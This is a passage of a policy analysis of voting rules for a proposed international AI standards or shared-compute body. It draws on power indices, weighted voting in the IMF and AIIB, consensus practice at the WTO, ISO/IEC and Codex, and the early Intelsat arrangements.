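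Now suppose the founders cap any member at 30 votes and give the surplus to the two small members, who then have 15 each. Under a simple majority, the leading power is decisive in 8 cases, each middle-sized member in 6 and each small one in 4. The leading power's index falls to 8/28, or 29%. Under a two-thirds rule, the leading power has no veto, because the others' 70 votes are enough to pass a decision without it. It is decisive in 5 of 21 cases, the same number as a middle-sized member with 20 votes.

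| Leading power's votes | Rule | Its normalised Banzhaf index | Its Penrose measure | Veto | Proposals that pass if all vote at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Simple majority | 50% | 75% | No | 44% |
| 40 | Two thirds | 45% | 63% | Yes | 31% |
| 30 | Simple majority | 29% | 50% | No | 44% |
| 30 | Two thirds | 24% | 31% | No | 22% |

Combining the cap with the two-thirds rule weakens the leading power most, but it also makes the body least able to act.

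Felsenthal and Machover warn against using the normalised index to compare different rules. When the threshold rises to two thirds, with no cap, each middle-sized member's index rises from 17% to 18%, even though that member is decisive in four cases out of 16 under both rules. Its share rises only because the leading power's falls. The Penrose measure does not have this defect.

Neither number distinguishes a member's power to pass proposals from its power to stop them. The sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures of the two in 1971. The five members can vote in 32 ways, and under a simple majority the proposal passes in 14 of them. The leading power could have stopped it in 12 of those 14 (86%) by changing its vote. Under the two-thirds rule the proposal passes in 10, and the leading power could have stopped it in all 10. But it could have rescued a failing proposal in only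 10 of 22 cases (45%), compared with 12 of 18 (67%) under a simple majority.

The higher two-thirds threshold makes it harder for the leading power to pass its own plans and easier for it to block everyone else's. A state that fears a discriminatory safety standard would be safer under this rule, but one that relies on a yearly vote for its computing time might be worse off.

The Shapley–Shubik index gives the leading power 50% under a simple majority, the same as the Banzhaf index. Under a two-thirds rule, the Shapley–Shubik figure rises to 57% while the Banzhaf figure falls to 45%. Felsenthal and Machover explain that the two indices measure different things. Penrose and Banzhaf were concerned with influence over whether a proposal passes, while the Shapley–Shubik index estimates how much of a fixed prize each member can expect when the winners divide it. Coleman thought such prizes were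 unusual, because most bodies vote on whether to take an action that affects everybody. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that anyone can give a consistent definition of power as an expected share of a prize.

Most votes in an AI standards body would be of the kind Coleman considered ordinary, where members decide whether the body should act. But a shared compute body would also have to divide a limited number of chip-hours among its members, which is closer to sharing a prize. A leading power with a veto could demand extra chip-hours in return for its consent, so the Banzhaf index might understate its strength.

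### From a share to a veto

There is a simple test for a veto that does not require counting cases. Call a member's share of the votes *w* and the required majority *q*. The other members hold 1 − *w* between them. The member can block a proposal alone if this is less than *q*, which means that it has a veto when

*w* > 1 − *q*

A state can block a decision alone if it holds more than 33.3% of the votes under a two-thirds rule, more than 25% under a three-quarters rule, or more than 15% under an 85% rule. The founders of a body therefore have to choose the cap on voting weight and the threshold together. A 30% cap removes the leading power's veto under a two-thirds rule but can leave it in place under a three-quarters rule.

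Under a simple majority rule, a member with more than half the votes has full control. It can pass anything alone, and the others can pass nothing without it, however they divide the remaining votes, so their power indices are all zero. One proposal for a shared AI project would give the United States 52% of the votes, which under this rule gives as much control as 90%. Under a two-thirds rule, a member with 52% could still block everything but would need partners with another 14.7% to pass anything.

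The IMF's most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so a state or group with more than 15% can block them. The United States is only just above that level, with 16.49%, according to Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*. The next largest shares are Japan's 6.14%, China's 6.08% and Germany's 5.31%. Together, these three hold 17.5%, enough to block a decision. China, India, Russia and Brazil could not block one, because together they hold only 13.5%.

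The United States holds 17.42% of IMF quotas, the members' financial subscriptions, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. Its voting share is lower because the IMF gives every member the same number of basic votes on top of its quota-based votes. A planned 50% increase in quotas would not affect the American veto because it would leave voting shares unchanged, as Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains.

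Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that the United States has protected its veto over major decisions while letting its voting share in such bodies decline, which made room for new members and reduced its financial commitment. Letting the share decline makes sense because, with a share between 15% and 50%, extra votes would help Washington win ordinary decisions but would add nothing to its veto under the 85% rule. The United States also has considerable informal influence in the IMF that does not depend on its votes.

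Petróczy calculated the normalised Banzhaf index of all 191 members at different thresholds. When a decision needs only half of the votes, the United States has 23.26% of the power, well above its share of the votes, and Japan has 5.54%, slightly below its share. At 85%, the American figure drops to 2.91%, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's. If members vote at random, a proposal that reaches 85% usually does so narrowly, and the loss of any large member would defeat it, so all four countries are decisive about equally often. But only the United States can defeat a proposal that every other member supports, and the index does not measure this difference.

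Power matches vote share most closely at a threshold of 58% or 60%, depending on how the difference is measured. At 58%, the United States would have 16.94% of the power and would need more than 42% of the votes for a veto. Petróczy recommends that governments negotiate over thresholds as well as votes, since votes are usually tied to contributions or economic size and are hard to change. A moderate threshold might suit an AI body whose largest member had a share similar to that of the United States in the IMF, but it would not restrain a member with 72% of the votes.

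A member can gain power even when it loses votes. Fischer and Schotter proved in 1978 that the votes in any weighted system with at least seven voters can be redistributed to produce this result. Petróczy cites a study of an earlier IMF reform in which this happened to 38 countries. Negotiators who agree on a cap would need to recalculate every member's power afterwards.

China's position in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded in 2016, resembles that of the United States in the IMF. The Congressional Research Service puts China's share of the votes at 26.4%. Under the AIIB's Articles of Agreement, a "Super Majority" needs two thirds of the governors, one from each member, holding at least three quarters of the total votes. China can therefore block any decision that requires this majority, including electing or removing the bank's president and changing the size of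 its board of directors. The directors also need three quarters of the votes to decide on major financial and operational policies. They applied this rule in December 2025 when they revised the bank's policy on financial risk, according to AIIB's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

The requirement for two thirds of the governors makes this a double majority. China cannot get its candidate for president elected without the support of two thirds of the members, however many votes it has. But the requirement does not remove a veto that a member already has through its share of the votes.

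China's share of the votes is only slightly above the 25% it needs for a veto. The bank divides 12% of the votes equally among all members and gives each founder another 600 votes, which reduces China's share. If enough new members joined and China did not increase its stake, China could fall below 25% and lose its veto.

Most other decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, so absences increase the voting share of the members who attend. The governors can meet when a majority of them are present, provided they represent at least two thirds of the total votes. If only two thirds of the votes were present, China's 26.4% of all votes would be almost 40% of those at the meeting. That would still not give it control, but a member with 40% of all votes could have a majority at such a meeting. The founders of an AI body could avoid this by requiring a percentage of all votes, as the bank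 does for a Super Majority.

### The square-root rule

Penrose also wanted power divided among countries of different sizes so that every citizen would have the same influence on the final decision, whichever country they lived in. If each government votes in an international council as the majority of its citizens wish, a citizen's influence is the chance that their vote decides the outcome at home, multiplied by the chance that their country's vote decides the outcome in the council.

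A citizen's vote decides the outcome at home only when the other voters split evenly. With *N* voters who decide independently and at random, the chance of this is about √(2/(π*N*)), which is 8% in a community of 100 voters and 0.8% in one of 10,000. The second community is a hundred times larger, but each of its voters still has a tenth as much influence at home. To give its voters equal influence over the council, it needs ten times as much power there. In general, a country's power should be proportional to the square root of its population, so a country with four times as many people should have twice as much power.

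The rule concerns power, so the founders still have to choose voting weights that produce it. If each state's votes are proportional to the square root of its population, its share of the power roughly matches its share of the votes when the threshold for passing a decision is about 1/2 + 1/√(π*M*), where *M* is the number of member states. For a union of 27 states of varied size, this threshold is 61%.

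Poland tried to bring the square-root rule into the EU in 2007, during the negotiations that led to the Treaty of Lisbon. Under the existing Treaty of Nice, Germany had 29 votes in the Council and Poland had 27, although Germany had 82 million people and Poland 38 million. The planned double majority would give Germany more than twice Poland's weight in the population count. Using the square roots of the populations would have reduced the ratio to about one and a half. The Polish government campaigned under the slogan "the square root or death", but found almost no support and gave way at a summit in Brussels that June. In return, the EU postponed the double majority until 2014 and let members ask for the old rules until 2017.

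Poland's case had reasonable mathematical support, but the other governments could see that Poland would benefit. The mathematics also depends on citizens making up their minds independently. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, examine what happens when citizens influence one another. If a whole population tends to vote the same way, perhaps because everyone follows the same national debate, opinion in large countries no longer splits almost evenly, as the square root law requires. It would then be fairer to allocate votes more nearly in proportion to population.

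If an AI body set votes by the square root of population, the United States would have about half as many votes as China or India, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. Founders could instead use the square root of each member's computing power. Suppose one member has 72% of the compute, another has 10% and six more have 3% each. Their votes would be 39%, 14% and 8% each. The largest member would lose its automatic majority, though it would keep a veto under a two-thirds rule. Penrose's argument does not support this use, because it is about equality between people, and there is no reason to give chips equal influence. Members would have to defend the compute formula as a compromise between equal votes and votes by contribution.

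### Members that tend to agree

The indices treat every combination of members as equally likely, but real governments have friends and rivals. Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, think this makes the indices useless for explaining EU decisions. Their example is a council of seven equal members in which five votes are enough to pass a proposal. Each member has an index of one seventh, and there are 21 possible groups of five.

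Garrett and Tsebelis then place the members on a line from 1, which wants the least European integration, to 7, which wants the most. A group of members 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 could never form without member 5, because any change that both 4 and 6 preferred to the existing policy would also suit 5, and the others could not stop it from voting yes. Only three of the 21 groups have no such gap, namely 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Members 3, 4 and 5 belong to all three, while 1 and 7 belong to one each. If only these groups are counted, members 3, 4 and 5 each have 3/15 of the power, and 1 and 7 each have 1/15.

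They conclude that indices overstate the power of governments with extreme views. They remark that governments are not like gas molecules in a container, where any two may meet. Britain, for example, had as many votes as Germany but was often isolated because it attached so much importance to national sovereignty.

Garrett and Tsebelis's second complaint is that power indices ignore who writes the proposals. Suppose the existing policy is member 1's preferred one, and an official who wants as much integration as possible can make a proposal that is hard to amend. The official needs the votes of members 3 to 7. Member 3 is two steps away from the existing policy, so it will accept anything less than two steps away on its other side. The official can propose a policy just short of member 5's position and win. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999),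 Garrett and Tsebelis add that no index, however sophisticated, can capture this kind of procedural advantage.

In the five-member AI body, the leading power has 40 votes and a Banzhaf index of 50% under a simple majority, but it could have complete control or none, depending on alliances. If the two small members depend on its chips and always vote with it, the three have 60 votes and win every time. It never wins if the other four members always oppose it, because they also have 60 votes together.

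Defenders of the indices reply that a voting rule may last for decades, and that the people who write it cannot know who will be allied with whom by then. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which does not promise that everyone will do equally well. An index measures only the power that comes from the rule itself, as if from behind a "veil of ignorance" about everything else. On this view, Germany and Britain had equal voting power, and Britain's isolation came from British policy. Lane and Berg, and Holler and Widgrén, also argued that indices are suited to designing institutions under uncertainty. Garrett and Tsebelis replied in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999) that uncertainty should not be modelled as if all outcomes were equally likely.

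The reply is convincing for a body whose members cannot foresee their interests, but governments often can. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn complained that the governments bargaining over votes at Nice knew well which rules would benefit them. The founders of an AI body would also know, for example, which states buy their chips from the leading power and which rely on it for defence. They would know much less about who will lead in AI in twenty years.

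A cautious state could calculate the indices and then test the rule against the alliances it thinks most likely. In the five-member body, the 30-vote cap reduces the leading power's index from 50% to 29% under a simple majority. But the surplus votes go to the two small members. If those members depend on the leading power, the three still have 60 votes. If the surplus went to the middle-sized members instead, the three would have 50 votes, one short of a majority.

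## Does a consensus rule protect weaker members?

Consensus protects a weak state even when it is alone, because a single formal objection stops a proposal, whereas a weight cap or a high threshold protects it only if enough others vote with it. In the five-member body with 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 votes, consensus would make the weights irrelevant. Of the 16 ways the other four members could vote, each member would be decisive in only one, when all four are in favour.

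Many small states value this equality. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) describes a May 2024 debate at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in which the African, Caribbean and Pacific states called the consensus principle "non-negotiable" and argued that it shields the poorest members from power politics. Van den Bossche, who once chaired the WTO's appeal court, adds that governments are more likely to comply with decisions they have accepted.

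Under a consensus rule, every member has a veto, including the leading power. A weak state can stop the body from harming it, but it cannot make the body do anything a stronger member opposes.

### The price of agreement

The classic analysis of this cost is *The Calculus of Consent*, a 1962 book by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock that underlies Posner and Sykes's trade-off between exploitation costs and decision costs. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a decision rule for a group before knowing which issues will come up. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. They note in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would always choose unanimity if decision costs were zero.

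Agreement gets harder to reach as a voting rule requires more votes, and the difficulty rises fastest as the rule approaches unanimity. Suppose a new safety standard is worth 100 to ten states together, and one of them demands 50 for its vote. If eight votes are enough, the others can use another state's vote instead. Under unanimity they must pay or lose the whole 100, and the next state can make the same demand. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock compare a group of 51 people who must all agree with a group of 100 that decides by a majority of 51. The number who must agree is the same, but in the larger group 49 others could replace anyone who holds out.

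*The Calculus of Consent* concludes that different decisions need different rules. A person would want near-unanimity before the group could take away property, but would accept an easier rule for ordinary public services. In a shared compute body, cutting a member off from chips it has paid for would therefore require near-unanimity, while an easier rule would be enough for choosing the format of a safety report.

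The theory assumes that whoever chooses the rule expects to suffer from delay like anyone else. This fits states less well, because a leading power with its own data centres can wait for years while its poorer partners have no computing power at all. Such a power can use delay to extract concessions, so consensus may hurt the weak members more than the strong one.

### When nobody can enforce a majority's decision

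A majority vote achieves little and protects nobody if the losers ignore it. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, start from the fact that no outside authority can force a government to comply. A government will obey an unwelcome decision only if it would lose more from the collapse of future cooperation than it gains by disobeying now. Unanimity avoids this problem because every government that has to act has agreed to.

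Invented numbers can illustrate the model, which their 2003 working paper sets out in full. Five states vote on a series of safety rules, each of which works only if all five apply it. Each rule brings every state a benefit of 10. Applying it places a burden of 4 on a state that favours it and 16 on a state that opposes it, so supporters gain 6 and opponents lose 6. Each state is equally likely to favour or oppose a rule, independently of the others. If any state disobeys, cooperation ends for good.

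| Votes needed | Average gain per state from each proposal | How much a state must value the next decision, relative to the present one, to obey when outvoted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1.13 | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.75 | 89% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.19 | No minimum |

A simple majority is worth six times as much as unanimity if states obey. But a government that expects to lose office soon, or a body that votes only once in several years, might fall below 84%, and then only unanimity works. Raising the threshold to four votes makes disobedience more tempting, because an outvoted state still saves 6 by disobeying, while the cooperation it puts at risk is worth less. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that the best rule is either the most efficient majority or unanimity.

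Members who often agree can sustain majority rule more easily. If the five states shared the same view on half of all issues, the figure of 84% would fall to 74%, because cooperation would be worth more. High stakes make majority rule harder to sustain. On a rare issue where an outvoted state would lose 18 instead of 6, the figure would rise to 94%. Under a range of conditions, the model therefore supports unanimity for sensitive subjects and majority votes for technical ones. Payments to the losers can also help, but they cannot solve the problem when governments care little about the future.

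Maggi and Morelli assume that the members are alike, which is a serious limitation here. Suppose future cooperation were worth only half as much to the leading power as to the others, because it could manage alone. It would then obey when outvoted only if it valued the next decision at least 91% as much as the present one. If every member valued the next decision at between 84% and 91% of the present one, the four others would obey when outvoted but the leading power would not. A majority rule would then bind only the weaker members, even though it formally applied equally to all.

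A shared compute body might be able to enforce its decisions by cutting off access to its chips. That would weaken Maggi and Morelli's reason for unanimity, because outvoted members could no longer disobey freely. It would strengthen Buchanan and Tullock's reason, because a weak member would have more to fear from being outvoted.

### How powerful states steer consensus in the WTO

The WTO has 166 members and makes its rules by consensus. It inherited this practice from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose treaty allowed majority votes with one vote per country. Once developing countries outnumbered rich ones, they could have outvoted the United States and Europe under that rule. Consensus prevented this, so it protected stronger members as well as weaker ones.

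Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) examines why powerful states tolerate a rule that gives everyone a veto. It distinguishes bargaining that follows the formal rules from bargaining in which states use power from outside them. In the second kind, the size of a state's market counts as an "invisible weighting" of its voice. A consensus can then leave some members much better off than others, or even some worse off than before.

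According to Steinberg, the United States and the European Community controlled the agenda. They worked out proposals with a few others in "Green Room" meetings, then brought the full membership a package that was hard to amend. An objector had to reject the whole package, including the parts it wanted. The formal right to object was still useful to the powerful states, because it showed them how much the others would tolerate and made the outcome look legitimate.

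The United States and the European Community also used the threat of leaving. At the end of the Uruguay Round in 1994, they joined the new WTO and ended their obligations under the old GATT. A developing country that disliked the new patent rules could refuse to join, but its objection would not preserve the old terms, and it would lose its guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

Pressure on individual governments is harder to document. Focus on the Global South's *Power Politics in the WTO* (2003), based on interviews with developing-country delegates to the 2001 Doha conference, describes intimidation, threats and bribery. Focus on the Global South campaigns against the WTO, and delegates who gave way had reason to blame pressure, but their accounts fit Steinberg's theory. *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out more generally that members are not equally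 able to keep up a veto. A small state also has to attend the meeting to block a decision, since consensus requires only that no member present objects.

Larger developing countries can use a consensus rule to block proposals they oppose. In February 2024, 126 members, 90 of them developing countries, asked the WTO to adopt an agreement that would make foreign investment easier and bind only those that signed. India refused because it objects to negotiations that not all members have approved, and it wants the WTO to deal with older promises to developing countries first. South Africa and Türkiye later joined India in opposing the agreement. Many of the states whose request India blocked were much poorer than India, so the veto did not simply protect weaker members from stronger ones.

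Consensus favours whichever side prefers what happens when nobody agrees. This is usually the side that likes the existing rules, but if a rule expires unless renewed, the advantage goes to those who want it to end. From 1998, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on downloads and streaming, a promise they had to keep renewing. Rich countries wanted to make it permanent, while developing countries worried about lost revenue. It lapsed in March 2026 when ministers meeting in Yaoundé could not agree, as Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports.

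A compute body that allocated chip-hours by consensus every year would face the same question. If last year's shares continued during a deadlock, a weak member could refuse a worse deal without losing anything. If unallocated chips went back to the country that supplied them, the leading power would win every deadlock.

### The appeal judges

The United States has used the consensus rule to disable the WTO's appeal court, the Appellate Body. The court should have seven judges and needs three to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments as judges' terms ran out, and by December 2019 fewer than three remained. In November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

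The United States complains that the judges created obligations that governments had never accepted, and its officials list 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. A complaint of this kind may be justified, since a state has a fair claim not to be bound by rules it never agreed to. But the refusal also lets a government that loses a case block the ruling by appealing to a court that does not exist. Governments have done this 25 times, according to Mail & Guardian.

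The WTO's founders tried to prevent this kind of obstruction by reversing the GATT rule, which let the losing side block a ruling. Now a panel of judges goes ahead, and its ruling takes effect, unless every member objects, including the winner. The United States could turn down Brazil's first request for a panel in November 2026, but it cannot block a second one in the same way. However, the founders kept ordinary consensus for appointing appeal judges. Van den Bossche describes another gap, which appeared when Venezuela requested a panel on American trade restrictions. The United States blocked the meeting's agenda, so the request never came up.

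By March 2026, 61 other members had joined a substitute arrangement that settles appeals by arbitration. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* credits it with resolving two cases. The arrangement helps a small state only in disputes with others that have joined, and the United States has not joined.

The danger for an AI inspectorate is that a leading power could accept strict inspections when it joined, then refuse year after year to approve the chief inspector. Its partners would lose the protection that had persuaded them to join, even though they still had a formal veto.

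### How ISO and IEC approve a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards for everything from screws to software. Their members are national standards bodies, some of them private. Their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, has a subcommittee, SC 42, that writes the standards for AI. Each country has one vote.

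ISO and IEC define "consensus" differently. *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) defines it as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition is not a veto. These rules have applied to both organisations since 5 October 2026 and replace the separate supplement for JTC 1, according to a letter from ISO (2026) to its committees.

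A standard normally goes through the stages below. "Participating members" are the countries that take an active part in the committee.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote, normally for 12 weeks | Two thirds of those voting approve, and at least five of them nominate experts (four in a committee of 16 or fewer) |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | Consensus in the group |
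| Committee | Countries comment on the draft for 8 to 16 weeks, and the group revises it as often as necessary | The chair judges that there is consensus; in case of doubt, two thirds of participating members voting may be enough |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks | Two thirds of participating members voting approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final draft for six weeks | The same two conditions as at the enquiry stage |
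| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | No further vote |

Abstentions do not count in these votes. Votes against a draft standard do not count either unless they come with technical reasons, so a government cannot easily object on political grounds alone. The committee can skip the approval stage if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes. The chair can decide to skip the committee stage.

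A draft must meet both conditions at the enquiry stage. Suppose 40 participating members vote and 28 approve. That is 70%, which meets the first condition, but the 12 negative votes are 30% of the total, so the draft fails the second. If ten other national bodies also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 24% and the draft passes. No country can block a standard alone, whatever its size. The European Union's members can cast up to 27 votes, while the United States and China have one each.

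So neither weaker members nor the leading power has a veto. Most of the weaker members' protection has to come while the experts are still drafting. The chair and the secretariat have considerable discretion then, because they decide whether opposition comes from an "important part" of the interests concerned. They must hear objectors and try to resolve the dispute, but they may record the objection and carry on. However, if two participating members disagree with the secretariat's plan to move a committee draft forward, the committee must discuss it at a meeting, and opponents can appeal.

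The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, runs the secretariats of SC 42 and its parent committee, JTC 1. The ISO/IEC (2024) supplement lists ANSI's New York office as JTC 1's address. A secretariat organises meetings, compiles comments and proposes how to deal with them, which gives ANSI influence beyond the vote count. This does not give the United States control of the result, because two thirds of the participating members must still approve a standard.

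SC 42's standards are voluntary in principle, but under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are supposed to use international standards as a basis for their own regulations. A country that loses a vote in SC 42 may therefore still have to explain why its AI rules differ from the standard.

### The contest between China and the United States

American and European officials have worried for some years that China is using standards bodies to favour its companies. Part of the evidence is that Chinese nationals have held senior posts. Zhang Xiaogang was president of ISO from 2015 to 2017, Shu Yinbiao was president of the IEC from 2020 to 2022, and Zhao Houlin headed the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, from 2015 to 2022. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, then won the ITU post by 139 votes to 25 against a Russian candidate.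 Chinese officials can point out that ANSI holds the two secretariats that matter most for AI.

Such posts are a rough measure of influence. The president of ISO does not decide what goes into a standard, but the secretary of a small subcommittee might affect it considerably. The number of proposals a country makes is no better a measure, because a company can submit many that are never adopted.

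A consensus rule can stop a technically strong member from turning its own design into the world standard. Under the ITU's traditional procedure, any state at the final meeting can block a standard that has policy or regulatory implications. In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei and its partners asked the ITU to work on "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols. Western governments and many engineers objected that it would give states more control over users, and the ITU did not adopt it. The rule protects weaker members only if someone understands a proposal well enough to object, and many poorer countries cannot send experts to every group.

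### A vote by the narrowest margin

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards on behalf of the UN's food and health agencies. It tries to reach consensus but can vote by simple majority if that fails. In July 2012 it voted on safe limits for residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The United States, Brazil and Canada wanted the limits so they could export meat more easily. The European Union, China and Russia opposed them.

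The limits passed by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. If one supporter had changed sides, the proposal would have failed on a tie. On the losing side, the EU and China kept their bans, and Russia restricted American meat within months. Maggi and Morelli would predict this outcome for an issue with high stakes and members who disagree.

The vote still mattered because the WTO treats Codex limits as a benchmark. A country with stricter rules may have to justify them scientifically if an exporting country brings a case. The losers therefore faced legal pressure from a standard that almost half of those voting had rejected. European officials complained that such a narrow vote damaged Codex and its tradition of consensus. Mistrust was already high, since Codex had approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29 in 1995. Members later argued for years about a similar drug,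 zilpaterol, and settled the matter with another vote in 2023.

The effect of the voting rule is hard to separate from that of the underlying dispute. Europeans distrusted these drugs before 2012, and a deadlock would have angered the exporters instead. But the case suggests that a bare majority vote is a poor way for an AI standards body to settle a safety question when large members have already committed to a position.

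### Ways out of deadlock

WTO members have discussed reform since 2022 without narrowing their differences much, as Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) shows. Nearly all say they want to keep consensus, but *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) finds that many also suggest ways to qualify or avoid it. Naidu explains that the consensus rule is hard to change because two thirds of members can put forward an amendment to it, but the amendment takes effect only if every member accepts it. The founders of an AI body should therefore assume that they will have only one chance to choose its decision rule.

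China has proposed that any member blocking a decision should give clear reasons, negotiate with the others and accept help from a mediator. This might discourage a member from blocking decisions over unrelated grievances. It would have made little difference in the dispute over the appeal judges, since the United States has explained its objections at length for years.

**A fallback vote** lets members vote if consensus fails. The WTO already has one for most decisions, with one vote per member, but members have hardly ever used it. They did so to admit Ecuador in the mid-1990s. The WTO's dispute rules require consensus to appoint judges and provide no fallback vote. *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* recommends a "visible shadow of a vote", meaning that the mere possibility of a vote should make members more willing to compromise.

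Which states benefit from the prospect of a fallback vote depends on how votes are distributed. With one vote per state, a leading power would have to bargain seriously because it might lose. If votes were proportional to computing power and the United States had 72% of them, it could wait for the search for consensus to fail and then win the vote alone. China and 28 other states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). That organization also has a fallback vote.

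**Consensus minus one** lets a proposal pass over a single objection. The ITU uses a version of it to approve routine technical standards at meetings. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, now the OSCE, adopted a narrower version in January 1992 for gross violations of its members' commitments, and used it that year to suspend Yugoslavia.

Consensus minus one might well have saved the Appellate Body, where the United States has been the lone objector. It could have overridden India's objection in February 2024, but not after South Africa and Türkiye also objected. A leading power can usually find at least one ally to object with it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, the OSCE could not realistically have suspended it under this rule, because Belarus would have objected too. A small state with no allies is easier to isolate, so the rule may take protection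 from the members that need it most.

**Opt-outs** let the majority go ahead while the objector stays out. China and the European Union have argued that no member should have to accept new obligations, but that a few should not stop the rest. The WTO's treaty forbids general reservations, though three quarters of the members can grant a temporary waiver. Groups of members can also make agreements outside the organisation. By May 2026, 60 members had agreed to keep digital trade among themselves free of duties.

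Letting states opt out suits AI standards that are useful even if some countries ignore them, such as a common format for test results. It works badly for a limit on dangerous models, where one large exception could defeat the purpose. If the leading power opts out of the limit, the others may be bound by a rule that no longer protects them. The founders could avoid this by making a rule take effect only once states with, say, 90% of the world's computing power had accepted it. That would give the United States a veto over the rule, but the others would not be bound unless the United States was too.

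**Requiring consensus only on some subjects** is the remedy with the most theoretical support. It follows from Buchanan and Tullock's distinction between types of decision and from Maggi and Morelli's result on high stakes. In the WTO, Australia has proposed keeping full consensus for fundamental decisions and using a lighter rule for procedural matters. Van den Bossche would consider voting when a member abuses consensus to block an agenda, the choice of a chair or the appointment of a judge.

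States may disagree about which decisions are procedural. In the 2024 debate, the United States suggested starting with more tolerance on procedural questions, but it kept blocking the appointment of appeal judges. Most members see those appointments as routine, while the United States sees them as a question of how far judges may bind it. An AI treaty could list in advance which decisions need consensus. It might require consensus for new obligations and for any cut in a member's guaranteed computing time, but let a qualified majority appoint inspectors, adopt agendas and pass the yearly budget. Any deadlock over the list would then occur before states joined, when a weak state could still refuse to sign.

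## Do limits on one member's votes work where members share equipment or money?

States that jointly own costly equipment must keep deciding what to buy, who may use it and what to charge. Deadlock on any of these could leave the equipment idle, so such states usually allow votes and look for other ways to restrain the largest contributor. The most instructive case is Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide communications satellite system. The United States began there with an absolute majority of the votes and later accepted a cap on its voting weight.

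### Intelsat under an American majority

In the early 1960s the United States was far enough ahead in communications satellites to build a global network alone. Instead, Congress authorised a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 and told it to find foreign partners. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces this choice to the Cold War. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and a network that reached developing countries, whereas the telephone company AT&T was planning a network that would mainly serve rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan to counterbalance the Europeans.

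The temporary agreement that the partners signed in August 1964 gave each member votes equal to its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid (UK Treaty Series, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). COMSAT held 61% for the United States, Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so COMSAT could make them alone.

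A special rule applied to fourteen matters of greater importance, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. At the start this meant 73.5% of the votes, because COMSAT, the American member, held 61%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so COMSAT needed some European support. The Europeans, with 30.5%, could block a proposal if they stayed together.

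After 60 days, however, the margin fell to 8.5 points for several decisions about the first satellites. Canada, Australia and Japan together could supply exactly that, so Europe could only delay these decisions for two months. The other members could not pass anything important against the United States, because together they had only 39%.

The agreement also protected the American majority as membership grew. The founders' quotas shrank in proportion when other states joined, but newcomers could take no more than a combined 17%, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%. Growth threatened Europe's position more. If non-European states had taken the full 17%, the original European members would have had about 25%, and COMSAT could have got the extra 12.5% it needed from other members.

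COMSAT also had influence because it managed the system as well as casting the American votes. It drew up the annual budget, recommended which satellites to build and evaluated suppliers' bids. The members' committee had to approve contracts above $500,000, but COMSAT had usually written the proposal. Garrett and Tsebelis think power indices leave out this procedural advantage.

The other members accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The agreement required a conference on permanent arrangements, which were to give every party a chance to help set general policy. All sides expected the American technological lead to shrink by then, according to Forethought, so the Europeans expected to have more bargaining power. The United States cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and was willing to accept less influence later.

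Despite the promise, a deadlock at the conference would have left the American majority in place, because the temporary agreement was to stay in force until a new one replaced it.

### The 40% cap

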